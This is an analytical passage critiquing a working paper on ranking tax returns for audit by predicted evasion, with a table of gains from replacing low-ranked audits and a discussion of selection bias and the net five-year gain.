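The models explained only 13% of the variation in detected evasion and 8% in recovered evasion, but they ranked groups of returns well. Dropping the tenth of early audits with the lowest predictions, office by office, would have lost 3.1% of detected evasion and 2.8% of recovered evasion. The worst 9% recovered less than the €1,700 that an audit costs the agency. This evidence is strong, because the agency had audited every one of those returns. The researchers then replaced the dropped audits in three ways:

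| Replacement for the worst 10% of early audits | Detected evasion | Recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Late audits with the highest predictions | +39% | +29% |
| An average late audit | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Highest predictions among all returns, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

The working paper put the first gain in detected evasion at 38%. Part of that gain comes from moving audits towards other kinds of taxpayer, since it fell to about 18% when replacements had to come from the same income band or the same sector. The choice of target also matters, since a model aimed only at detected evasion raised recovered evasion by 10%, and one aimed only at recovery raised detected evasion by 8%.

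The 83% and 65% figures are the least reliable, because they depend on the model's predictions for returns that nobody audited. The 41% for type A came from the same extrapolation. Battaglini and colleagues call the results speculative.

Returns with higher turnover and taxable income get audited sooner. To defend their use of late audits, the researchers compared returns with the same predicted evasion and found that early and late audits uncovered similar amounts. Officials also told them that the selection criteria do not change with the age of a return. The researchers excluded the 3% of audits started by the finance police or customs, which may have been based on other information.

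This shows that late audits resemble early ones, but not that either resembles the returns the agency never audits. Suppose an office uses the warning sign to pick 100 type A returns soon after filing and another 100 four years later. Both groups would have a hit rate of 41% and pass the comparison, while only 8.7% of the unaudited returns contain violations. The working paper has some evidence of this kind of difference. Battaglini and colleagues found smaller gains when they drew a random pool of unaudited returns as large as the pool of late audits, and concluded that audited returns are "positively selected". They measured those gains with the model's predictions, which can reflect only recorded differences, so hidden selection would probably widen the gap.

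The 39% also overstates the agency's gain over the whole five years, because it would have made those late audits anyway. If all the early audits together found 100 units of evasion, the worst tenth found about 3 and their replacements found about 42, so the swap raises the early total to 139. But the later total falls by 42, and the agency has to fill the vacated later places with returns it would otherwise never have audited. If those returns yielded as much as an average audit, they would add about 10, for a net gain of 7 over the five years, which is close to the 6.5% in the table's second row. Bringing audits forward still has some value, because a firm may close before the agency can collect.

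The agency would gain even if audits of the new returns found much less than average, because they would have to find only about 3, roughly a third of the average, to match the audits that the model rejected. The agency could learn whether never-audited returns reach that level by auditing a few hundred of them at random.
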